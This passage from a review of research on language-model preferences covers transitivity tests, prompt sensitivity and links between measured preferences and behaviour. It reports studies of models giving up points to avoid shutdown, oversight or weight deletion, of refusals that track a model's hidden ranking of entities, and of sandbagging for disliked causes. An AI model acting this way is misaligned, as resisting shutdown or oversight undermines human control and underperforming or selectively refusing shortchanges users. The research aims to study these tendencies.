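The ladder scores do not rise with capability, whereas Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence does. Among the GPT-5.4 models without reasoning, the score rises from 25.3% for Nano to 54.1% for Mini, then falls to 41.3% for the full-size model. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0%, slightly above the full-size GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

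Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, might make the small model more coherent than the larger one, but they did not test this. Distillation does make a model's size a poor guide to what it has learned.

In the same study, larger models do make more consistent direct comparisons. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Nano ordered every pair of tiers correctly on 24 of the 100 ladders, Mini on 56 and the full-size model on 70. With reasoning, the figures were 64, 79 and 85. The surveys measure this kind of consistency most directly, and the two studies agree that it improves with size.

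The conflict is therefore about the narrower question of whether a preference for one option over another survives when the first gets slightly better. The ladders are good evidence that in current models it often does not. They are weaker evidence about capability, because they cover few model families, six of the 16 configurations are versions of GPT-5.4, and the main score rewards insensitivity to differences between tiers. A model that became more capable and responded to more of those differences could therefore score lower.

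### Strong stochastic transitivity

Falling ladder curves also break a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a chooser picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time. The rule requires it to pick x over z at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. If it picks the nets over the library 70% of the time and the library over the park 80% of the time, it should pick the nets over the park at least 80% of the time.

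The rule follows from assuming a single scale with the same noise on every option. The distance from x to z is the sum of the distances from x to y and from y to z, so it is at least as long as either, and the higher option wins more often when the distance is longer. A ladder breaks the rule if, for example, the better library nearly always beats the ordinary one and the ordinary one beats the park 80% of the time, but the better library beats the park only 60% of the time.

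Chawla and colleagues test the rule on four sets of 50 items. In one, a runaway car must hit one of two pedestrians, and the model chooses which. The pedestrians come from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on such dilemmas. They are much closer together in value than most of the original survey's outcomes, which makes this set a harder test. In the other sets, the model chooses the funnier joke, the US city with more people, or the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life.

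They measured the excess inconsistency, which they found in nearly every model and task, as the average amount by which sets of three items fall short of this rule. The excess remained within each combination of prompt wording and option order, so it is not just a result of pooling different prompts.

The size of the excess shortfall varies a great deal, however. On the pedestrians, it averaged about nine percentage points for OLMo 3 7B and three for Gemma 4 31B. On city populations, it was 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B, which is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

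The test also covers fewer models of choice than "any single ordering" implies, because it assumes equal noise on every option, whereas Mazeika and colleagues fit a separate variance for each outcome. Suppose that on Thurstone's scale the nets have a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 7.5, while the library has a mean of 1 and the park a mean of 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The nets then beat the library 53% of the time and the library beats the park 84% of the time, but the nets beat the park only 66% of the time. These choices break the rule, even though the means put the three options in one consistent order.

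Unequal noise cannot produce a cycle in the majority choices, though, and Chawla and colleagues give an example of one. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

### How consistent orderings add up to a cycle

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several orderings, each consistent, and that different answers come from different ones. The idea is an old puzzle about voting, which the Marquis de Condorcet formalised in the eighteenth century. Suppose a model advising on a grant uses each of these orderings a third of the time:

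| Ordering | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nets | Library | Park |
| 2 | Library | Park | Nets |
| 3 | Park | Nets | Library |

The nets rank above the library in orderings 1 and 3, the library ranks above the park in orderings 1 and 2, and the park ranks above the nets in orderings 2 and 3. The model therefore prefers the first option in each of these pairs two thirds of the time, which forms a cycle that asking the questions more often will only confirm.

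To look for such mixtures, Chawla and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(x \succ y) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(s_{x,k}-s_{y,k})}}\right]$$

Each ordering k has its own scores s and a weight π, the share of answers that come from it. The term α is the share of that ordering's answers that are effectively coin tosses, which allows for models whose responses include a statement that they are picking at random.

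The researchers allow up to five orderings and calculate an effective number from their weights. Three equally weighted orderings count as 3, while two orderings weighted 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. The table omits two Qwen models because each had a fit in these columns that failed the researchers' convergence checks.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|
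| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The human answers to the moral dilemmas gave 2.57. The most common human ordering, with a weight of 59%, ranks children and pregnant women above executives and criminals. Another, with a weight of 26%, favors doctors, executives and other high-status people who are obeying the law. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the first, with a rank correlation of 0.68. The human figure of 2.57 pools the answers of many people who disagree with one another, so it is not a benchmark for one person.

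The mixtures predict new choices fairly well. When the researchers hid a fifth of the pairs and fitted both kinds of model to the rest, the mixture usually predicted the hidden choices at least as well as a single ordering did. The mixture improved most on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. The extra orderings are therefore unlikely to be just overfitting, but a different complex model might have predicted the hidden pairs equally well.

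Mixtures are not the whole explanation, because Gemma 4 31B has one effective ordering on the moral dilemmas and still violates strong stochastic transitivity there. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise might be correlated between comparisons, and that choosers who compare several features can also produce cycles. The buyer of Christmas ornaments, who attends to a different colour in each pair, is one such chooser.

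DeepSeek-R1's count of 4.89 also needs caution because it is close to the limit of five. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five. A count near the limit may only mean that a mixture of orderings describes the choices poorly.

### Several orderings in questions of fact

Cities have only one correct order by population, but four of the seven models had more than two effective orderings on this question of fact, and OLMo 3 7B had nearly five. Several orderings are therefore not necessarily a sign of plural values.

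Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and trace some of it to particular cities. For example, DeepSeek-R1's main ordering puts Denver, the nineteenth largest city in the United States, 41st out of the 50 cities tested, while two other orderings, with a combined weight of 41%, put it third. The model may be using different shortcuts in different answers, such as how famous the city is or how large its metropolitan area is, rather than holding two opinions about Denver's value.

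In a moral dilemma, a model might likewise respond to a pedestrian's age in one answer and to whether the pedestrian is crossing legally in another, without having two moral outlooks. The orderings offer limited help in telling whether a model has more than one outlook, since some make little moral sense. For example, one of Gemma 3 12B's orderings protects pregnant women but sacrifices a child in a stroller.

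The best evidence for plural values comes from models with one ordering on facts and several on morals. Gemma 3 12B, for example, has a count of 1.00 on both factual tasks and 1.93 on the moral dilemmas. But Gemma 4 31B has one ordering on both facts and morals and about three on jokes, so there is no general divide between facts and values. A count of 1.00 also does not prove that a model has knowledge or good judgment. Chawla and colleagues suspect that some models have one ordering of half-lives because they have too little information about half-lives and fall back on a single uninformative ranking.

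The study also can't show whether a model would keep to one ordering through a series of related choices, because each question is a separate prompt and the fitted mixture draws a new ordering for every answer. A model that did keep to one ordering would be consistent within each conversation, even if its answers pooled across conversations formed a cycle.

### Trading points against shutdown

Mikaelson and colleagues test whether models trade one thing against another coherently. They adapt a game from *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), in which Geoff Keeling and colleagues told models that a high-scoring move would cause them pain. A model is told to maximise its points, then picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many. In the new version, picking 3 also brings a penalty at a stated level from 0 to 10.

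The five penalties are shutdown, human oversight, deletion of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the network), reduced computing power and restricted capabilities. In a sixth version, picking 2 brings free time instead. The researchers put each question to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 50 times at every level. A model that weighs points against penalties should pick 3 when the penalty is low and stop at some higher level. The researchers call the level at which a model picks 3 half the time its switching point.

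Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved roughly like this. Its switching point was 8.5 for oversight and 5.2 for restricted capabilities, but only 0.5 for shutdown. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up points to avoid any chance of deletion, but did not respond significantly to the level of anything else. These numbers don't show which outcome a model is most averse to, because level 5 means a 50% chance of deletion but an unspecified period of oversight.

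The eight models and six outcomes make 48 combinations. In 23 of them, the level had a statistically significant effect on the choice, and in 15 of those the switching point lay within the scale. Mikaelson and colleagues count only five of the 48 as coherent trade-offs, class 17 as weak, and find no trade-off in the remaining 26.

The figure of five is too low, because a case counts as coherent only if the share of answers moves in one direction across all 11 levels. One small dip is enough to demote a strong response. In 11 of the 17 "weak" cases, the share changed by more than 70 percentage points between its highest and lowest values. In five of those 11, four from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one from GPT-4o, it ranged from 0% to 100%.

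The 26 cases without a trade-off are ambiguous. A model that always picks 3 has done what the prompt told it to do, and its choices fit a simple preference for points above everything else. A flat response counts against a model here but passes the ladder test. In both tests, a flat response is compatible with coherent preferences but is poor evidence of them.

Some of the responses are harder to defend. The fitted curve implies that GPT-4o picked 3 only about 10% of the time when the level of shutdown was zero, which the prompt defined as no shutdown. It gave up points even though there was no penalty to avoid, presumably because the prompt contained the word "shutdown". The researchers class only one case as a smooth, gradual trade-off, which is Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to restricted capabilities. However, the prompt for that penalty mistakenly described its scale in terms of shutdown,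 so it is unclear which penalty the model was responding to.

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoid shutdown only to keep earning points. They told models that this was the final round, which should remove that motive. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed, and GPT-4o became more averse to oversight, so future points do not seem to explain those responses. GPT-5's aversion to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers take as partial support for the points motive. But the smaller sample may fully explain this result, because they collected only a fifth as many answers in this version and the estimated effect of each level barely changed, from −0.20 to −0.16.

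Nothing happened to the models whichever number they picked, so the game measures stated preferences.

### A test with only two features

Ladders and games both rely on judgments about what makes an outcome better. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, mostly avoid this by asking 12 models to choose between investment portfolios that differ only in expected return and risk. The models answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. For the open models, the researchers read the network's scores for the letters instead of counting answers.

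Picking a token at random according to its probability is mathematically the same as adding noise to each token's score and picking the highest. Every one-letter answer therefore fits a random utility model. This fit doesn't show whether the language model has stable preferences, because the network computes new scores for each prompt. Researchers have to compare its answers across prompts to find out.

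In the simplest comparisons, all 12 models always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, once the researchers had corrected for option order. Cycles were rare. When a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it also preferred the first to the third at least 95% of the time, except for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did so 86% of the time. The ladder study found similar consistency when models compared two tiers of the same ladder. Models seem to be consistent when the options differ in one or two clear respects, and most of the inconsistency appears when they compare unlike things.

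How strongly the models prefer one portfolio to another is much less stable. Buchanan and Foster add a third portfolio that is worse than both others in return and risk. A standard random utility model predicts that the odds between the first two will stay the same. They score the stability of these odds from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change and 0.5 means a threefold change. Average scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12, or about a fifteenfold change, for Gemma 4 31B.

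Gemma 4 31B nevertheless ranked portfolios consistently in 97% of the sets of three used to test for cycles. This is a problem for any method that infers how much a model values something from how often the model chooses it, including the method used to estimate exchange rates between lives. A fitted scale could put the options in the right order and still be badly wrong about how much more the model values one than another.

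## Rewording the question: prompt sensitivity and framing in value judgments

The surveys and the stricter tests mostly keep the question the same and check whether the answers are consistent with each other. When researchers reword the question, language models often change their answers. Fewer than a tenth of answers change in some experiments, and more than half change in others. The rate depends on what the researchers altered, how evenly balanced the question was, and what they counted as a change.

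### Which changes should make no difference?

A model has no reason to choose differently when a researcher swaps the order of two options, relabels them 1 and 2, or asks which one it "would select" instead of which one it "prefers". Negating a statement gives it no reason to change its judgment either, as long as the researcher reverses the answer before comparing the two. For example, anyone who agrees that a hospital should override a patient's refusal of treatment ought to disagree that it should not.

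Other changes might give a model a reason to answer differently. People who describe their own quarrels tend to leave out whatever makes them look bad, so a judge might sensibly reach a different verdict when an outsider tells the same story. Adding a "no preference" option lets a model give an answer that was previously unavailable. A model asked to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict may notice something while writing, even though it has no new facts. A different answer after one of these changes is weaker evidence of instability than a different answer after relabelling.

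Random sampling also makes models change some answers when the question stays the same, so a reversal rate is hard to interpret without a baseline.

### Political and cultural questionnaires

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz of 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option, and the quiz places them on a left-right axis and a libertarian-authoritarian axis. By early 2024, researchers had given it to language models in 12 papers, 10 of which used prompts meant to force a choice. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that without such a prompt, three of the four GPT models they tested never picked an option, and the fourth did so once.

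They then forced GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to choose, using ten versions of the question that differed by only a word or two. GPT-3.5's position on the chart changed depending on whether they asked how it "perceives" the propositions or asked it to "state" its opinion. The two positions were farther apart than Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's on the same chart in 2020. Across the ten versions, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral to 14. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart throughout, so their broad leaning was much more stable than their individual answers.

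Röttger and colleagues also asked for open-ended answers, such as a blog post that takes a clear stance. Compared with their quiz answers, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions and Mistral on 23, while neither switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any. If the models' positions had shifted issue by issue, some changes should have gone in each direction. A simpler explanation is a general tendency to agree in the quiz or to disagree in essays.

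Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar problems in studies that compare models' values with those of different countries. They gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and either reversed the list of answers or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. The models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation across the countries' averages. A study could therefore place a model closer to one country than to another because of how it listed the options.

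In a second experiment, the models compared job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Changing the number of points on the rating scale had small effects. Asking the models for reasons before the rating had some of the largest effects, but of all the changes, it could also most easily improve a judgment.

One possible remedy is to read the answers differently. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) put questions from the World Values Survey to models, using three styles of prompt, reversed options and new labels. They compared the probability of the option's letter, the probability of the whole written answer, and the answers in sampled text. All three measures varied a great deal. A measure that gave every option the same probability on every question would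 be perfectly stable but tell us nothing, as they point out, and the ladder test has the same weakness.

### "Should" and "should not"

Negation gives an unusually clear test because we know the right pattern of answers in advance. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) put 14 dilemmas to 16 models, sampling each question 30 times. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The prompt gives the model either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", and the model must agree or disagree before giving its reasons. Agreeing with the first statement or disagreeing with the second counts as endorsing the robbery.

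| Models | Endorsement under "should" | Endorsement under "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 77% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% |

The small models' 77% endorsement rate under "should not" means that they agreed with those statements 23% of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with the "should" statements. Because they rejected about three quarters of the statements with or without the word "not", the 77% does not mean that forbidding robbery makes them approve of it.

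Some of the commercial models' swings may come from the form of the question. In the robbery case, the US models' endorsement rose from 40% to 98%, which means they almost always disagreed with "He should not rob the store". But the prompt did not explain what agreeing or disagreeing referred to, so a model could have answered "disagree" to express disapproval of the robbery.

Human coders read 198 of the responses and found many mismatches of this kind. The simple count treated 102 responses as endorsements, but 39 of them were not, and 25 of those 39 opposed the action in their written reasons. Under the coders' labels, overall support for the proposed actions was 34% with the "should" wording and 26% with "should not". The sample is small, but it suggests that forced answers exaggerate the instability and can even reverse its apparent direction.

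Someone who thinks an action is permitted but not required can reject both "should" and "should not" without contradiction. This hardly matters here, since the coders found that only one of the 198 responses took this position.

The effect of negative wording also varies between tests. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) tested eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions about social stereotypes. On a multiple-choice test, the models' answers were about twice as biased when the question had a negative tone. On open-ended prompts that invited harmful answers, all eight models gave more harmful answers to the positive versions. A test that uses only one kind of wording could therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

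### Retelling the same dispute

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 of these posts and had a language model rewrite them in 11 ways. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) then judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was to blame, or asked for more information. On a smaller set of posts, the researchers also changed the instructions without changing the story.

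| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as a different trivial detail | 7.5% |
| An added remark that favours or blames the narrator | 10.8% |
| A retelling from a different point of view | 24.3% |
| The same instructions, moved to the system message | 22.5% |
| Explanation before verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| No instructions, so that the model gives free advice | 55.0% |

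Small edits probably have a minor effect, though Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard it as noise because the models disagreed with themselves on 8.3% of posts when nothing had changed. The 8.3% is the share of posts on which three runs were not unanimous. The 7.5% rate of changed verdicts after small edits comes from comparing one new answer with the majority of those three runs, and chance alone would produce a rate below 8.3% in that comparison. GPT-4.1 changed 7.3% of its verdicts after small edits, although its three runs differed on only 3.9% of posts.

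Besides changing the grammar, the retellings remove the forum's jargon, which is a clue that the story comes from a place where commenters usually side with the narrator. A third-person version also hides that one party to the dispute is the source. The 24.3% therefore includes both sensitivity to wording and what might be a reasonable response to different evidence.

The added remarks are even more like reasons for changing a verdict. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is relevant to blame. "I don't think I did anything wrong here" also made models blame the narrator more often, which is harder to justify. In one post, a man had tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of a cup of caffeinated tea. When this sentence replaced his closing question, three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him.

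Moving the instructions gives the clearest evidence of instability because their wording stays the same. Changing whether they appeared in the system message, where operators normally put standing instructions, changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that instructions matter more than how the story is told, but their figures don't quite support this. They tested the instruction changes on a smaller set with equal numbers of four verdicts. That set had more than the usual share of contested cases, so its rates will look high next to those from the full set.

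The 55% for free advice also needs careful interpretation, because another model had to sort the advice into the five verdicts, and two people doing the same task agreed on only 66% of a sample. Models also gave no verdict in 21% of cases, and a model that offers sympathy and practical tips instead of a verdict has not contradicted an earlier one.

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of emphasis and rewording separately. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each made choices in cases about moral dilemmas, medical triage, court judgments and conflicting personal obligations. The researchers then either paraphrased the case or reframed it in favour of the option the model had rejected.

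| Type of reframing | Choices reversed by reframing | Choices reversed by paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Stressing particular values | 36–47% | 18–22% |
| Contrasting short-term and long-term effects | 23–38% | 16–23% |
| More vivid language | 9–17% | 11–19% |

Vivid language had no more effect than an ordinary paraphrase. Stressing values had about twice the effect, but it is debatable whether the facts stayed the same. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which many readers would take as a different description. The paraphrase results are better evidence of instability, because these small models reversed roughly one choice in five when the researchers changed only the words.

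### Longer answers and changes of role

People seldom ask a chatbot for a one-letter answer. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compares short answers with long ones in five families of small models. For the short answers, a model chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. Each action stood for several values, so a model might choose between one that stood for honesty and courage and another that stood for privacy and independence. Because the values behind an action win or lose together, the researchers scored them with an algorithm designed to rate individual players in team video games. For the long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments in order of importance, and a value scored higher the earlier it appeared.

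The two rankings correlated only weakly, though assistant training modestly improved the match. Rankings from 10 and 20 arguments were closer to each other than to the ranking from five.

This is weak evidence that the models' values changed with the length of the answer, because the two methods measure different things. A writer may open with the most obvious argument but base the decision on a different one. The long-form rankings were also noisy. OLMo 7B's differed considerably between samples of the same prompt, which limits how closely they could match any other ranking.

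*VALCON* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model applies a principle consistently when its role changes from writing a case to judging it. The model receives a principle and writes a case that complies with it or violates it. The researchers then clear the conversation and ask the same model to judge the case under the same principle. The judgment matched the intended label in 99.8% of cases for GPT-5.1, using Chinese prompts, and in 71.0% for Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct. The version of the Qwen model that reasons before answering scored 98.9%.

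When the researchers checked 200 disagreements by hand, they traced 82% to the writing stage, where the model had not produced the kind of case it was asked for, and only 15% to reversals by the judge. If those proportions held for the lowest-scoring model, it would have reversed its judgment in about 4% of cases. Because the prompt supplies the principle, the test measures whether a model applies a given rule consistently and provides little evidence about which values the model would favour by itself.

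### How utilities can stay stable while answers change

Mazeika and colleagues tested their own method by rewording the questions and found much more stability. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typos. They also rephrased the question and replaced the labels A and B with others, such as Red and Blue or One and Two. They fitted a new set of utilities for each version, and these sets correlated highly with one another in both models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

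High correlations are compatible with many changed answers. Suppose that the utilities under two wordings follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. For two outcomes picked at random, the gap between them under one wording then also has correlation ρ with the gap under the other. The chance that the two gaps have opposite signs, so that the preference reverses, is

$$P(\text{reversal}) = \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}$$

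with the angle in radians.

| Correlation between wordings | Pairs that reverse |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% |

If a model's utilities under two wordings had a correlation of 0.95, one preference in ten would still depend on the wording. Nearly all the reversals would involve outcomes with similar utilities. The chance of reversal is 38% if the gap under the first wording is a tenth of the standard deviation of all such gaps, and about 0.1% if it is a full standard deviation. Moral dilemmas are deliberately close choices, so a model could have very stable utilities across 500 assorted outcomes and still change its answers to most of the dilemmas when they are reworded.

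The format of the question explains more of the difference. If a new wording makes a model slightly more inclined to say "agree" to everything, many of its answers to the Political Compass will change, but its ranking of the propositions may stay the same. When a model chooses between two outcomes, a bias that affects both equally cancels out. Asking in both orders also cancels a bias towards the option listed first or second. Mazeika and colleagues' method is therefore less vulnerable than an agree-or-disagree quiz to some of the most common distortions.

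Their checks were also narrower than the other experiments, covering two models from one developer and always forcing a choice between two options. They are good evidence that GPT-4o's overall ranking does not depend on the language or the labels, but they did not test whether the ranking would change with a neutral option, a longer answer or a different narrator.

### What does it mean when a model always picks A?

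Pooling the two orders removes position effects from the data, but researchers disagree about what those effects mean. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model which always picks A is expressing indifference in the only way a forced choice allows. GPT-4o chose a car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car regardless of order, but when the sum was $3,000 it answered A in both orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a similar habit but favoured B. Across many models, treating such answers as fifty-fifty made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

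The better fit shows that the model has an ordering that the habit hides, but it doesn't show that the model is indifferent when it answers A in both orders. A model might instead treat the first position as a small bonus, answering A in both orders whenever the options differ by less than the bonus and choosing by content otherwise. Averaging the orders would improve the fit for this model too, although the bonus is masking a preference.

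Slightly improving one option, as in the philosophers' test for gaps, could distinguish indifference from the other explanations. If GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose $3,500 over the car in both orders. If it still answered A both times, it would have either a masked preference or a true gap. The published example jumps from $1,000 to $3,000 to $10,000, so it doesn't show how wide the range of amounts is over which the model answers A in both orders.

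Evidence from portfolio choices gives some support to the view that position bias reflects indifference. Buchanan and Foster found that the bias appeared only when two portfolios were identical or nearly so, where the choice makes little or no financial difference.

In other models, the position bias is far too strong for this explanation. Wang and colleagues count cycles as incoherent even when position causes them, but they also estimated the size of the bias separately from the appeal of the tasks. Llama 3.3 70B was again the most extreme case. On occupational tasks, it would choose the first task about 72% of the time even if, without the bias, it would choose the second 99% of the time.

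The favoured position also varies with the material. Mistral Large would choose the second of two equally attractive questions about 80% of the time, but the first of two equally attractive occupational tasks about 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also switches from the second position to the first. If these models express indifference by choosing a particular letter, that letter differs between questions and tasks.

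Whether position bias counts as incoherence therefore depends on its size. Mazeika and colleagues are right to average it away when it only breaks ties. But when it overrides large differences, the model's actual choices are unreliable in the way Wang and colleagues describe, even if averaging can recover a sensible ranking from them.

A more direct test of indifference is to offer the model a neutral answer. Khan and colleagues did this for Mazeika and colleagues' most controversial result, the unequal exchange rates between lives in different countries. They asked GPT-4o to compare 11 countries in pairs, in both orders, on a rating scale. It favoured some countries over others when the scale had four points and no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" for every pair when the scale had five points.

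Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the format produces the preference. But a model with no leaning should also have shown no preference on the four-point scale once the researchers combined the two orders, and GPT-4o still showed one. It may have a weak leaning that appears only when it has to choose, or assistant training may have taught it to answer that all lives are equal whenever it can. The experiment does show that GPT-4o doesn't express the unequal values when it can give a neutral answer.

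### Which judgments move most, and are newer models steadier?

Rewording changes verdicts most often in evenly balanced cases. In the Reddit study, verdicts that blamed nobody changed 54% of the time and verdicts that blamed everybody 51%, compared with 9% for those that blamed only the other party. Verdicts were also more likely to change after rewording on posts where the model had already varied between identical runs, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.49 depending on the model.

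The subject of a question also affects how stable a model's judgments are, though the evidence for this is thinner. Elkins and Chun measure each model's swing, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the gap between its highest and lowest endorsement rates across several framings. The average swing was 0.63 to 0.65 for dilemmas about finance, business and the military, and 0.36 for medical dilemmas. This may be because medicine has clearer shared rules, but the study included only two dilemmas in each field. Nair and Wang found that models ranked values more consistently in everyday dilemmas than on contested public issues such as crime and automation.

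Newer commercial models are generally steadier than small open ones, but they differ widely, and a recent release date doesn't guarantee stability. The swing was 0.18 for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, 0.37 for GPT-5.2, 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.64 to 0.86 for the four small models. The exact ranking means little because the margins of error are wide and these scores come from the forced answers, which exaggerate instability.

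Reasoning before answering seems to help with simple errors. It cut Grok 4.1's swing from 0.47 to 0.20. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models that reason had an average position bias equivalent to choosing the favoured position about 64% of the time between equally attractive options. For models that don't reason, the figure was 79% on questions and 92% on occupational tasks. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most capable models in that study, were at 61% or below on both.

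Reasoning helps less when the case is contested. van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four earlier reasoning models on the Reddit disputes, and the models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts. Verdicts were least stable on posts where the models rechecked their conclusions in their written reasoning, probably because the hardest posts prompted the most checking. Reasoning makes a model less likely to miss the word "not", but longer reasoning may not settle a case where the considerations on each side are nearly equal.

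## Whether measured preferences guide what models do

To find out whether a model's preferences guide what it does, researchers measure them in one setting and look for their effects in another. So far, measured preferences predict a model's advice well and its choices between tasks to some extent. They have little or no effect on how well the model does a task, even when a good result is supposed to bring about something it prefers.

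### Donation advice

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured five leading models' preferences among 72 entities, then observed the same models in separate conversations. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They don't identify the models or say what kind of entities they used, beyond mentioning that a user might donate money to one.

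To measure the preferences, the researchers had the models choose between the entities in all 2,556 possible pairs and also rank 36 of the entities in a single list. The two orderings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 in every model. As a check, the researchers had the models sort the same names alphabetically. The models did this almost perfectly, and the alphabetical order was unrelated to the preferences.

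In the next experiment, a user who had won $1,000 in the lottery asked which of two entities to give it to. The models' advice correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 entities, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91.

The prompts make these figures less impressive. The preference question is which entity has the "most positive impact on the world", not which one the model prefers, and most people would use roughly the same standard to choose where to donate. The $100,000 prompt even includes an instruction to give more to "more useful" entities. The advice on pairs also matched the preferences on pairs better than the two preference measures matched each other, although the two comparisons cover different numbers of entities. Changing the topic from impact to donations seems to have mattered no more than changing the format from pairs to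 a list. The donation result is therefore mostly evidence that models repeat a judgment when asked for it again in a practical context.

This still affects users, because someone who asks where to donate gets an answer based on the model's own ranking, which they did not ask for and may not know exists. Slama and colleagues did not test nationalities, but their result makes it more plausible that the unequal exchange rates between lives would show up in advice about charities.

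### Refusing to give advice

Models often declined to choose between two recipients, so for the main experiments the researchers had them begin each reply with a statement of compliance. The researchers also asked the donation question without this statement, repeating each prompt up to 100 times until the model answered. All five models needed more attempts when a pair included entities they ranked low, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83.

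The refusals are better evidence of transfer than the advice, because nobody asked the models to express a judgment by refusing. Three of the models also gave different reasons for refusing, depending on the entity. When they refused to advise on entities in the top quarter of their ranking, they called the donation a personal decision 96–99% of the time. For the bottom quarter, they did so only 51–61% of the time and more often said that they had to stay neutral. A user who saw a single refusal couldn't tell that it depended on the model's ranking.

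However, the correlation does not show that the ranking causes the refusals. If the low-ranked entities are also controversial, training models to avoid controversy could produce the same pattern regardless of what the models prefer.

### Working for a cause the model dislikes

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a task than one could. If models did this for causes they disliked, some users would get worse help without knowing why, and safety tests could underestimate what a model can do.

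Slama and colleagues tested this with BoolQ, in which a model reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question about it. They told each model that the user was in a competition and would donate the $1,000 prize to a particular entity. Two models were more accurate when the prize would go to an entity they ranked higher, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. One showed a weaker trend in the opposite direction, and the other two showed no significant relationship.

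Even the stronger of the two effects was tiny. That model's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The correlation can still be high because each entity's accuracy is averaged over thousands of questions, which removes most of the noise.

Refusals on the reading questions were also inconsistent. One model refused more often when the prize would go to an entity it ranked low, and another when it would go to an entity it ranked high. Yet the second model had been more reluctant to recommend donations to low-ranked entities. A general tendency to help preferred entities would not reverse between tasks in this way.

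The researchers also tested models on agentic tasks, which take several steps and require tools such as web search and a command line. They compared each model's five favourite entities with its five least favourite on 53 general research problems and 16 cybersecurity challenges, and found no significant differences. But with only 1,325 attempts per group on the research problems, chance alone would often produce a gap of one or two percentage points, so the test could not have detected an effect as small as the one on BoolQ.

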